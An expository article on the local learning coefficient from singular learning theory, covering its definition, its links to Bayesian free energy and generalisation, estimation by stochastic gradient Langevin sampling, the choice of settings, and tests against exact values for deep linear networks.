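# The local learning coefficient: estimating it, checking its accuracy and comparing it with parameter count

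## What the local learning coefficient measures

A neural network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the data. The usual measure of a network's size is its parameter count, d. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters around a trained network shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss goes to zero. λ equals d/2 in the classical models of statistics but can be far smaller in neural networks, which is why researchers interpret it as an effective dimension. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry.

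Watanabe first defined the coefficient, for a whole model, and proved its main theorem in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999), though later authors usually date it to his 2001 journal article, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), posted that August, introduced the local version, which applies to a single minimum of the loss, and a way to estimate it by sampling. Zach Furman and George Wang joined as authors for a 2024 revision, which appeared at the AISTATS conference as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025).

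### Counting the parameters that are almost as good

Training uses a finite sample, so it usually settles on parameters slightly worse than the best ones. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, therefore start by asking how much of parameter space is almost as good as the best parameters. If only a tiny region is, the solution takes a lot of information to specify, and in that sense it is complex.

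To make the question exact, let L(w) be the population loss, the average loss of parameter w over the true distribution of data. (The training loss Lₙ(w), the average over n training examples, would change with every new sample.) Take a minimum w∗ of L and a small neighbourhood around it. V(ε) is the volume of the parameters in that neighbourhood whose loss exceeds L(w∗) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

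V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m, the multiplicity, counts how many coordinates tie for the smallest exponent once a suitable change of variables has turned the loss into a product of powers. When m is 1 the logarithm disappears. The law holds for analytic losses, those that agree with their own power series near every point. Networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU satisfy this. Networks with ReLU, which has a kink at zero, do not, so for them the theory is a guide without a guarantee.

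Two examples show how the exponent λ depends on the shape of the loss. Each has two parameters that range from −1 to 1. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. For the loss w₁², the second parameter has no effect, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. In both cases, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss curves upward.

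The shortcut fails for w₁²w₂⁴. The region where the loss is below ε runs along both axes, and integrating over the square gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The ε^(1/4) term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. But the loss is of sixth order at the origin, so the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is zero there. The shortcut therefore predicts λ = 0, which would mean that the region never shrinks. This is the main reason for defining complexity by volume, because the Hessian does not capture how the loss rises beyond second order. A related loss, a²b², is one of the worked cases in Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, and has multiplicity m = 2. Its two axes contribute equally, which makes the area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε).

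The exponent can also be interpreted in bits. Picking out a region that fills a fraction p of parameter space takes −log₂ p bits. Halving a small ε multiplies V(ε) by about 2^(−λ), so picking out the smaller region takes about λ more bits. That is one bit for the round bowl w₁² + w₂² and a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if each distribution it can express comes from exactly one parameter setting and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. That matrix measures how strongly the model's predicted distribution responds to small parameter changes in each direction, and it equals the Hessian of the loss where the model fits the truth exactly. The loss near the optimum of a regular model is therefore a bowl that curves upward in all d directions. The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is an ellipsoid whose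 axes all scale as √ε, so its volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The steepness of the bowl affects the constant c but not the exponent.

A model that is not regular is called singular. Neural networks are singular because many parameter settings compute the same function. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, which lets the corresponding row of the matrix before it change without affecting the output. Degeneracy is this freedom to change parameters while the loss stays exactly or nearly constant.

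Degeneracy can lower λ but never raise it above d/2. Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* shows this using the fact that the loss around a minimum w∗ rises no faster than some quadratic C‖w − w∗‖². The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum then contains a ball of radius √(ε/C), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). V(ε) cannot shrink faster than that volume, so λ ≤ d/2. Watanabe gives the example of a small network with four parameters, a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x), learning from data whose true function is zero. Its λ is 2/3, compared with 2 for a regular model with four parameters.

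A regular model with coefficient λ has 2λ parameters, so 2λ serves as an effective dimension. For Watanabe's network, it is 4/3. If the minima form a smooth surface and the loss curves upward in every direction off that surface, 2λ is the number of independent directions off it. At more complicated minima, 2λ may not be a whole number, and Lau and colleagues prefer to speak of degeneracy there because no actual subspace has dimension 2λ.

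Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, supplied a matching lower bound. They proved that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum never exceeds 2λ, which gives

rank of the Hessian ≤ 2λ ≤ d.

A change of coordinates splits the loss into a sum of r squares, where r is the rank of the Hessian, plus a remainder that is never negative. The squares alone would give λ = r/2, and the remainder can only shrink the region of low loss, so λ is at least r/2. For w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, the rank is 0, 2λ is 1/2 and the parameter count is 2.

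### Local and global coefficients

Different minima of one model can have different LLCs, even when they fit the data equally well. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. Away from the origin, it behaves like a multiple of w₁² near the w₂ axis, where λ = 1/2, and like a multiple of w₂⁴ near the w₁ axis, where λ = 1/4. The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among all the parameters that reach the lowest possible loss, here 1/4. It depends on the model and the data, while the LLC also depends on which solution training reached.

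Muta and Imaizumi calculated λ for a model closer to a neural network. The model multiplies a 3-dimensional input by a 2×3 matrix and the result by a 10×2 matrix, so it has 26 parameters, and the data come from a linear map of rank 1. Among parameter settings that reproduce this map exactly, λ is 7 where only the input matrix has rank 1, 10.5 where only the output matrix does, and 7 where both do. In the last case the Hessian has rank 12, and half that rank would give 6 instead of 7. All three values of λ are well below d/2 = 13.

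The same formulas give λ = 11 for the same architecture if the data come from a map of rank 2 instead. λ depends on the data distribution because the population loss is an average over that distribution, and a simpler target lets more of the parameters vary without raising the loss. Unlike a parameter count, λ therefore can't be given for an architecture without also specifying the data.

### Free energy and generalisation

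The coefficient's standing as a measure of complexity rests mainly on two theorems about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not choose one parameter setting. It starts from a prior distribution φ(w) over all of them and reweights it by how well each one fits the data, which yields the posterior distribution. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the free energy of a region of parameter space is

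Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over that region. The lower the free energy, the more of the posterior's weight the region holds. Watanabe's formula, in its local form, gives the free energy around w∗ to leading order as

Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w∗) + λ log n.

The next term is −(m−1) log log n, and the remainder stays bounded as n grows. The λ log n term comes from the volume law. After n examples, the weight of a parameter with excess loss ε is multiplied by about e^(−nε), so only parameters with ε up to about 1/n keep much weight. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. In a regular model, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models.

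In the formula, a lower coefficient can outweigh a higher loss when there are few enough examples. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but a coefficient 10 lower. If the constant terms are equal, the first region has more posterior weight until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at roughly 9,100 examples. After that, the region with the lower loss has more.

When regions have equal loss, the posterior eventually favours the one with the lowest coefficient, even if it has fewer free directions. Lau and colleagues constructed a two-parameter model with excess loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, whose optimal parameters are a line and an isolated point. For large n the posterior gathers around the point, although the line has a free direction and the point has none. This happens because the loss near the point rises only as the eighth power of distance, which gives the point a coefficient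 of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the line.

The other theorem concerns prediction. Let Gₙ be the generalisation error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between distributions) from the truth to the posterior's averaged prediction. If the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected value of Gₙ is

λ/n + smaller terms,

with the global coefficient in the place of λ. It follows from the free energy formula, because the expected error after n examples equals the expected increase in free energy from one more example, and λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. For Watanabe's four-parameter network the leading term is 2/(3n), a third of the 2/n that a regular model of the same size would have.

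Both results are theorems about Bayesian learning. They do not cover gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of training loss used to train neural networks in practice, and Levine calls the connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent a central open question. Two papers from 2026 narrow the gap. Muta and Imaizumi proved a bound that applies to any training method, provided the learned parameter lies within a small distance δ of a global minimum. With high probability, the parameter's population loss exceeds its training loss by at most the sum of a term proportional to √(λ/n), a term proportional to δ² and a small margin. The bound extends beyond the Bayesian setting, but it is a weak argument for using λ in particular. The proof first bounds complexity by the rank of the Hessian and then replaces the rank with the larger number 2λ, so the rank would give a tighter bound.

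In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) examined why training might favour degenerate solutions. Larsson modelled gradient descent with Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions and derived a candidate for its motion along the set of minima when the learning rate is very small. In this candidate motion, the parameters drift toward regions of lower λ, and the pull grows without bound as they approach. Larsson did not prove that the noisy process converges to this motion, and the method does not extend directly to the uneven noise of ordinary small-batch training.

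### Changing the coordinates

Many older measures of flatness are based on the curvature of the loss, so they can give different values for two networks that compute the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the curvature but not the function.

λ does not have this problem. Suppose a smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse carries the neighbourhood of w∗ to a new one, with each parameter keeping its loss. The change stretches or squeezes small volumes by a factor that varies from place to place, but in a small enough neighbourhood the factor stays between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume of the region below ε therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε). V(ε) itself can change a great deal: stretching one axis of the round bowl tenfold multiplies the area by ten at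 every ε. A bounded factor cannot alter the exponent, however, so λ stays the same, and so does m.

The invariance result requires a smooth inverse, as an example from the 2024 revision by Lau and colleagues shows. A model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 it computes the identity, with λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the lookup table, with λ = 1/16, so by this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution. Replacing w⁸ with a new parameter u would give both functions a coefficient of 1/2. The invariance result does not apply to this change because the inverse map u^(1/8) has infinite slope at zero. λ measures how much information one particular model needs to implement a function, and a different parameterisation of the same functions can rank them differently.

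## Estimating the coefficient by sampling near a trained network

Researchers cannot compute λ exactly for most networks. As Hitchcock and Hoogland point out in *From Global to Local* (2025), the only known method requires the change of variables that turns the loss into a product of powers, and finding it is intractable in general. Researchers instead sample parameters near the trained network and measure how much higher their loss is than the trained network's. They use an estimator that Lau and colleagues adapted from a result in Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2013).

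### From free energy to an average loss

Solving the free energy formula, Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w∗) + λ log n, for λ gives

λ ≈ (Fₙ − n Lₙ(w∗)) / log n.

The loss Lₙ(w∗) is easy to compute, but the free energy Fₙ is hard to compute because it is the logarithm of an integral over a neighbourhood that may have millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues made the problem manageable in three steps.

They began by removing the neighbourhood's hard boundary, which a sampler cannot easily respect. A Gaussian pull towards w∗ takes its place, so the sampler draws from the localised tempered posterior

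p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w∗‖²).

The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the sampler is pulled towards w∗, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly the distribution concentrates on parameters with low loss. At β = 1 the data have their ordinary Bayesian weight, and a smaller β lets the sampler visit parameters with higher loss.

The next step replaces the free energy with an average loss. Let F(β) be the free energy with the loss multiplied by β. Its derivative with respect to β is the average of n Lₙ(w) over the tempered posterior. Since F(0) = 0, the free energy F(1) equals this derivative at some β between 0 and 1. Watanabe proved that, for large n, the right β is approximately 1/log n whatever the model. The average of n Lₙ(w) at that temperature is called the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). Putting it in place of Fₙ gives the estimator:

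λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w∗)), with β = 1/log n.

The volume law leads to the same formula. When the multiplicity is 1, the volume of parameters with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the tempered posterior weights this volume by e^(−nβε). The excess loss therefore has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so nβ times the average excess loss is λ.

That argument would work at any temperature if the training loss equalled the population loss. But at β = 1, the samples lie so close to the optimum that random differences between the two losses are about as large as the excess loss. A higher temperature makes the excess loss larger relative to these differences. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) gives an expansion in which the remaining random error shrinks as 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces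 it by only about 30%.

The last step is the sampling itself. Standard samplers compute the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which is too expensive for large networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses a random batch of m examples instead. It starts at w∗ and repeats the update

w ← w − (η/2) [nβ ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w∗)] + noise,

where η is the step size, Lₘ is the loss on the batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each coordinate. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The batch losses, which the gradient calculation produces anyway, supply the average E[Lₙ(w)].

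Small errors in the loss matter because the estimator multiplies them by nβ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an error of 0.001 in the average loss shifts λ̂ by about 72.

### Proof and conjecture

By Watanabe's theorem, λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased (its average error vanishes as n grows) if the sampler stays inside a closed, bounded neighbourhood where no equally good parameter has a lower coefficient than w∗. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the Gaussian pull departs from this theory because it leaves some probability everywhere in parameter space.

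Lau and colleagues state that the WBIC and the free energy still agree in their two leading terms when both include the pull, but the coefficient in those terms might not be λ. They conjecture that it equals λ under certain conditions on γ, and leave the conditions and the proof to future work.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows why some condition is necessary. At w∗ = (0, 1), λ = 1/2, but the w₁ axis, where λ = 1/4, is only one unit away. A pull toward w∗ of fixed strength γ multiplies the weight of the nearest part of that axis by about e^(−γ/2), which does not depend on n. Because λ is lower on the axis, the axis's weight relative to the region around w∗ grows with n, so most samples eventually come from near the axis and the estimate tends to 1/4. γ would have to grow with n to keep the samples near w∗.

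The sampling step has no general guarantee either. Furman and Lau note that sampling with batches is no longer formally guaranteed to be unbiased. Hitchcock and Hoogland add that existing convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates that assumption when N is greater than 1, and related samplers can diverge in such cases. They consider it an open theoretical problem why SGLD still gives useful local measurements.

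### Which directions the estimate counts

A quadratic loss shows what the pull does to the estimate. Suppose the loss rises by ½hx² at distance x from w∗ along a direction of curvature h. The sampled distribution along that direction is proportional to exp(−½(nβh + γ)x²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average excess loss is then ½h/(nβh + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to λ̂:

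½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

Every direction with positive curvature adds exactly 1/2 to the true λ, however small the curvature. With n = 10⁶ and γ = 1, a curvature of 10⁻³ adds about 0.49 to the estimate, but one of 10⁻⁶ adds only about 0.03. The contribution is half its full value when the curvature h equals γ/(nβ), here 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate therefore effectively counts the directions whose curvature is above a threshold that depends on the user's settings. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives a more general formula that allows for a slope at w∗ and reduces to the same expression when the slope is zero.

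The threshold also makes the estimate depend on the choice of coordinates, although λ itself doesn't depend on them. Stretching an axis tenfold divides the curvature along it by 100. If γ stays the same, the direction that contributed 0.49 to the estimate now contributes 0.21.

These figures assume that the sampler has had time to spread out. After T small steps from w∗, a direction's contribution has reached only a fraction 1 − exp(−(nβh + γ)ηT) of its final value. For their largest linear networks, Lau and colleagues used 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸, so ηT was 0.001 and a direction of curvature 10⁻³ would reach about 7% of its final contribution. In such a short chain, 1/(ηT) roughly replaces γ, which raises the threshold from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.014.

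The pull has its full effect on flat directions only when γηT is well above 1. The table gives this product for several experiments by Lau and colleagues.

| Network | Step size η | γ | Steps per chain | γηT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, about 1,000 parameters | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| Linear, about 100 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 50,000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet18 image classifier (learning-rate runs) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 3,000 | 0.0006 |
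| ReLU digit classifier, 1.9 million parameters | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 400 | 0.4 |
| Small transformer, 3.4 million parameters | 10⁻³ | 100 | 200 draws | at least 20 |

In the linear networks and the ResNet, the pull had almost no effect on flat directions. The sampler stayed local because the chains were short.

At minima that are not quadratic, the estimate can approach λ extremely slowly even with perfect sampling. For the loss a²b², whose coefficient is 1/2, Cai found that the ideal estimate with a pull towards the origin is approximately

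1/2 − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58).

With nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 1/4, this is 0.43. Getting within 0.01 of the true value would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

### Choosing the settings

In Lau and colleagues' experience, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler barely leaves w∗ and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical error inflates the estimate, and eventually the chain diverges and returns NaN ("not a number"). Cai calculated the inflation exactly for the loss u², where λ is 1/2. The estimate was 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that size, and simulations closely matched both.

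For a quadratic loss, the update becomes unstable when η(nβh + γ) reaches 4, so the steepest direction limits the step size. The flattest directions that the user wants to count then determine how many steps the chain needs. Larger models tend to need smaller steps and therefore longer chains.

To detect a step that is too large, Lau and colleagues borrow a test from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes moves like those of SGLD but uses the full gradient, and it accepts a move from w to w′ with probability

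min(1, p(w′)q(w | w′) / (p(w)q(w′ | w))),

where q(w′ | w) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w. Rejecting some moves corrects the error caused by finite steps, so a low acceptance probability indicates a large error. In SGLD the user calculates this probability, perhaps at one step in twenty, without rejecting any moves.

The recommended average is between 0.9 and 0.95. The step size should be reduced if the average is below that range, and a larger step would save time if it is above. Lau and colleagues and Furman and Lau both reverse this advice, although their explanation of the test implies the correct version.

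**Chain length and burn-in.** The loss starts low at w∗, climbs as the sampler spreads out, and then levels off. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate is too low and the chain needs more steps. The estimate should also exclude the samples from the climb, called the burn-in. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in their linear network and ResNet experiments.

A negative estimate means the sampler has found parameters with lower loss than w∗. This can happen because the localisation strength γ is too small, or because training had not reached a minimum. Cai showed that when the loss is linear with gradient g, the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. In Cai's experiment with five small digit classifiers, the average estimate was −3,161 after one pass through the training data and did not become positive until the ninth pass.

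A larger γ can prevent negative estimates, but if it is too large, the pull toward w∗ overwhelms the gradient of the loss, and the samples barely depend on the shape of the loss around w∗. Smaller steps or shorter chains also keep the sampler close, but it may then explore too little. For difficult cases, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, with smaller steps and a longer chain.

The choice of settings affects the estimate even when sampling shows no visible problems. In the quadratic example, raising γ from 1 to 100 cuts the contribution of a direction with curvature 10⁻³ from 0.49 to 0.21. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same settings.

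**Number of chains.** Running several independent chains from the same w∗ shows how much the estimate varies by chance. Lau and colleagues ran four chains for their digit classifier and 20 for their transformer. Even if the chains agree, they may all share an error, such as stopping too early.

More recent work often searches for settings systematically. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrowed the range by choosing settings that reproduced known coefficients in a linear network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tried a range of values for η, γ and nβ and looked for a combination that was stable at every stage of training. It treated nβ as adjustable instead of fixing β at 1/log n. Both papers used SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients. This method did best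 in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark.

### Two checks without a known answer

Furman and Lau compared SGLD, using batches of 32, with MALA to test whether small batches distort the estimate. They used a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. They generated the training data from the network itself, so they knew a perfect parameter setting. The two estimates agreed for every dataset size from 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

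This is good evidence that batch noise did little harm in that network. But both samplers used the same temperature and step size, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether those choices were right. MALA was also too slow for a similar test on large networks.

For the other check, Furman and Lau rescaled a ReLU network without changing its function, by dividing one layer's weights and biases by a factor α and multiplying the next layer's weights by α. The estimate stayed the same, up to statistical error, as α varied over eight orders of magnitude.

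They needed a preconditioner to do this, because rescaling makes some directions so steep that plain SGLD would require impractically small steps. They set it by hand using the known value of α, which largely compensates for the rescaling. The check therefore shows that a suitable sampler can recover the invariance of λ. In a real application, nobody knows the right scaling in advance, so the sampler would have to estimate it.

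### Other estimators

Some alternatives keep the sampling but change the formula. In the gamma distribution described above, nβ times the excess loss has mean and variance both equal to λ. Toru Imai used this in 2019 to estimate λ from the variance of the loss, which doesn't require knowing the loss at the minimum. Takio and Suzuki kept the WBIC but replaced Lₙ(w∗) with the training loss of the Bayesian learner's averaged prediction.

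They compared the methods on a mixture of two Poisson distributions with a true coefficient of 0.75. With 750 examples, their estimates averaged 0.758 with a variance of 0.004. Imai's method averaged 0.754, which is slightly closer to the true value, but its variance was 0.017. Their experiments covered only small statistical models, so the lower variance may not carry over to neural networks.

Measuring the loss on batches also causes a problem for Imai's method, because it adds batch noise to the variance. Cai evaluated each sampled parameter on several batches, estimated the noise from how much the loss differed between batches, and subtracted it. In the digit classifiers, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value after 40 passes through the data.

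The corrected value still depends on localisation. For the same networks at that stage, it rose from 65 to 840 when Cai made the pull 64 times weaker. Cai therefore treats it as a measurement at a chosen scale rather than an estimate of λ.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure volume directly. They move outward from the trained parameters in random directions until the network's outputs differ from the original by a set amount, then calculate the volume from the distances. A simple average underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because most of it lies in rare directions where the distance is very long. They reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often.

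They object to the "ad-hoc localizing term" in the LLC estimator and to the many passes through the data that SGLD needs. Their method avoids both, but it measures the volume at a single tolerance, so it does not give λ. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^(360 million) that a random draw from the initialisation distribution would land in the neighbourhood of the trained network.

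## Testing the estimates against known values

To measure the error of an estimate, researchers need a network whose true coefficient they know. Most such networks are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinearity between them. A deep linear network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is far more complicated. If one layer multiplies by W₁ and the next by W₂, then for any invertible matrix A the layers AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ have the same product. The optimal parameters therefore form continuous families, which can cross one another, and the loss is degenerate throughout them.

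### Aoyagi's formula

Miki Aoyagi (2024), in *Consideration on the learning efficiency of multiple-layered neural networks with linear units*, derived the exact global coefficient of deep linear networks with any number of layers and any widths. Let the widths be d₀, …, d_N, including the input and output, and let r be the rank of the linear map that generated the data. The excess widths are Δᵢ = dᵢ − r. The formula depends on a set Σ of the ℓ + 1 smallest excess widths, whose sum is S. Three conditions determine how many belong to Σ:

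- Every excess width in Σ is smaller than every one outside it.
- S is at least ℓ times the largest excess width in Σ.
- S is less than ℓ times the smallest excess width outside Σ.

The global coefficient is then

λ = ½[r(d₀ + d_N) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½P,

where P is the sum of the products ΔᵢΔⱼ over all pairs in Σ, and

a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1),

with ⌈ ⌉ meaning "round up". So a is the remainder when ℓ divides S, or ℓ itself if there is no remainder. The first term of the formula is half the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank r, and the other terms come from the excess width.

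Hitchcock and Hoogland print "max" instead of "min" in the third condition, which can allow two different sets Σ that give different answers. The error does not affect their experiments, because they always use equal widths and Σ then contains every layer.

For two 4×4 layers that compute a map of rank 2, the three widths are all 4 and the excess widths are all 2, so ℓ = 2, S = 6 and a = 2. The four terms are 6, 0, −4.5 and 6, so λ = 7.5. The network has 32 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 16. For the 26-parameter network that Muta and Imaizumi analysed, with data from a map of rank 1, the formula gives 7, which matches the smallest of their three values.

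### Tests on networks of up to 100 million parameters

Furman and Lau used the formula to test plain SGLD on random networks in six size classes. For each network, they chose the number of layers and the widths at random and filled the matrices with Gaussian numbers. They then gave a matrix a random rank with probability one half. They used the network's own outputs as the training targets, so they knew a perfect parameter setting and could start the sampler there.

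| Parameters (approximate) | Layers | Widths | SGLD steps | Training examples | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

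They tuned the sampler once for each class. The estimates followed the formula's values closely in all six classes, across coefficients that span several orders of magnitude.

They repeated the test at minima found by 50,000 steps of ordinary training, and the estimates still agreed with the known values. This test is closer to how people use the estimator, since nobody knows a perfect parameter setting for a real network. The result also eased a worry Lau and colleagues had raised about using the same data to find the minimum and to estimate the coefficient there.

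Some runs failed because their chains diverged, and Furman and Lau do not say how many. Other runs had a low MALA acceptance probability, which suggests that the shared settings did not suit every network in a class. The paper shows the errors in plots but gives no average or spread for any class. Its main plot has logarithmic axes, which make a 10% error hard to see.

The AISTATS paper by Lau and colleagues reports the same experiments, with an identical table of settings and run counts. Lau and Furman are its first two authors, so it is not an independent replication.

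Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate during training, in linear networks with five inputs and five outputs. When the initial weights are very small, such networks learn the target one rank at a time and pause near a saddle point of the loss before each new rank. At each checkpoint, the researchers replaced the training targets with the network's current outputs, so the current parameters fit the new targets exactly. The estimate rose whenever the training loss fell.

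The estimate may have risen without any change in λ. If all the hidden layers are more than 10 wide, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 12.5 for every rank from 0 to 5. The chains had only 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶, so the estimate mainly reflected directions with a curvature above about 9. Curvature grows as the weights grow, so more directions pass that threshold. In networks this wide, the rise would reflect a real change in the loss landscape that λ does not measure.

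### Comparing a local estimate with a global minimum

The benchmark is flawed because the sampler estimates the LLC at one optimal parameter, while Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC across all optimal parameters. The formula's value is only a lower bound on the LLC being estimated. Furman and Lau acknowledge the difference and say they expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were.

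The formula's λ can differ widely from the LLC at a particular point. Suppose two 4×4 layers compute the zero map, which sends every input to zero. The formula gives λ = 6. But if the first layer is invertible, the product is zero only when all 16 weights of the second layer are zero. The loss then curves upward in 16 independent directions, so the LLC is 16/2 = 8. A perfect estimate of 8 would look 33% too high when compared with the formula. The gap can be larger in deeper networks. For ten layers of width 100 that compute the zero map, the formula gives 2,750, but the LLC is 5,000 at a point where one layer is zero and the others are invertible.

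Zero maps would have been rare in the benchmark, but the problem also affects maps of intermediate rank. In the rank-2 example, the minimum is 7.5, but the LLC is 8 wherever one layer is invertible and the other has rank 2. The random construction often produces such points because about half the matrices keep their initial full rank. A perfect estimate there would look about 7% too high.

The two values are equal when the layers are square and the map has full rank. Every layer must then be invertible, and the LLC is the same at every optimal parameter. For two 4×4 layers, the LLC is 8.

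The flaw could also hide a fault in the sampler. If SGLD underestimates the LLC and the formula's value is also too low, the errors partly cancel. The benchmark is good evidence that the estimates scale correctly from small networks to very large ones, but much weaker evidence that they are accurate to within a few percent.

### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by choosing optimal parameters whose LLC they could calculate. They relied on Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi's *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024). When all layers have the same width, the LLC at an optimal parameter depends only on the ranks of the individual layers and of the products of consecutive layers. For the zero map through two 4×4 layers, the LLC is 6 if neither layer has rank above 2, 6.5 if the larger rank is 3, and 8 if one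 layer is invertible.

The benchmark has two kinds of test point. At the most degenerate points, which the paper calls "special", every layer has the same rank as the whole map. The LLC at these points equals the global coefficient, so Aoyagi's formula applies exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland built these points by starting with diagonal matrices containing r ones and then applying random changes of basis, which make the weights look more realistic without changing λ.

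At the "generic" points, each layer has its own random rank. These points are usually less degenerate, and finding their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems. The number of problems grows so quickly with depth and width that testing generic points was feasible only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. The tests at the most degenerate points used networks of up to about 100 million parameters.

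They compared five samplers. Three were plain SGLD, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, and an Adam-like version that also averages recent gradients. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum and friction to the parameter updates, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs. Each sampler ran a single chain of 50,000 steps per network, with a million training examples and γ = 1.

At the most degenerate points in large networks, every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where plain SGLD was this accurate. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clear at 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000.

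A wide range of workable step sizes matters because a user who doesn't know the true coefficient cannot tune the step size to match it. An overly large step size is also easy to notice with RMSProp, because the estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum. The Adam-like sampler gets worse gradually, and its loss traces don't clearly show the problem.

The samplers ranked differently in small networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could test both generic points and the most degenerate ones. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but its estimates were consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, and larger steps mostly caused more numerical failures. The RMSProp and Adam-like samplers consistently overestimated the LLC at generic points, which the researchers cannot explain. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. All five samplers gave more variable estimates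 at the most degenerate points.

The evidence in favor of RMSProp therefore comes from large networks at their most degenerate points. Nobody knows whether it also overestimates at generic points in large networks, because finding the exact values there takes too much computation. The comparison of small networks also used the step size that gave each sampler its best average accuracy, so it shows how the samplers perform when the exact values are available for tuning.

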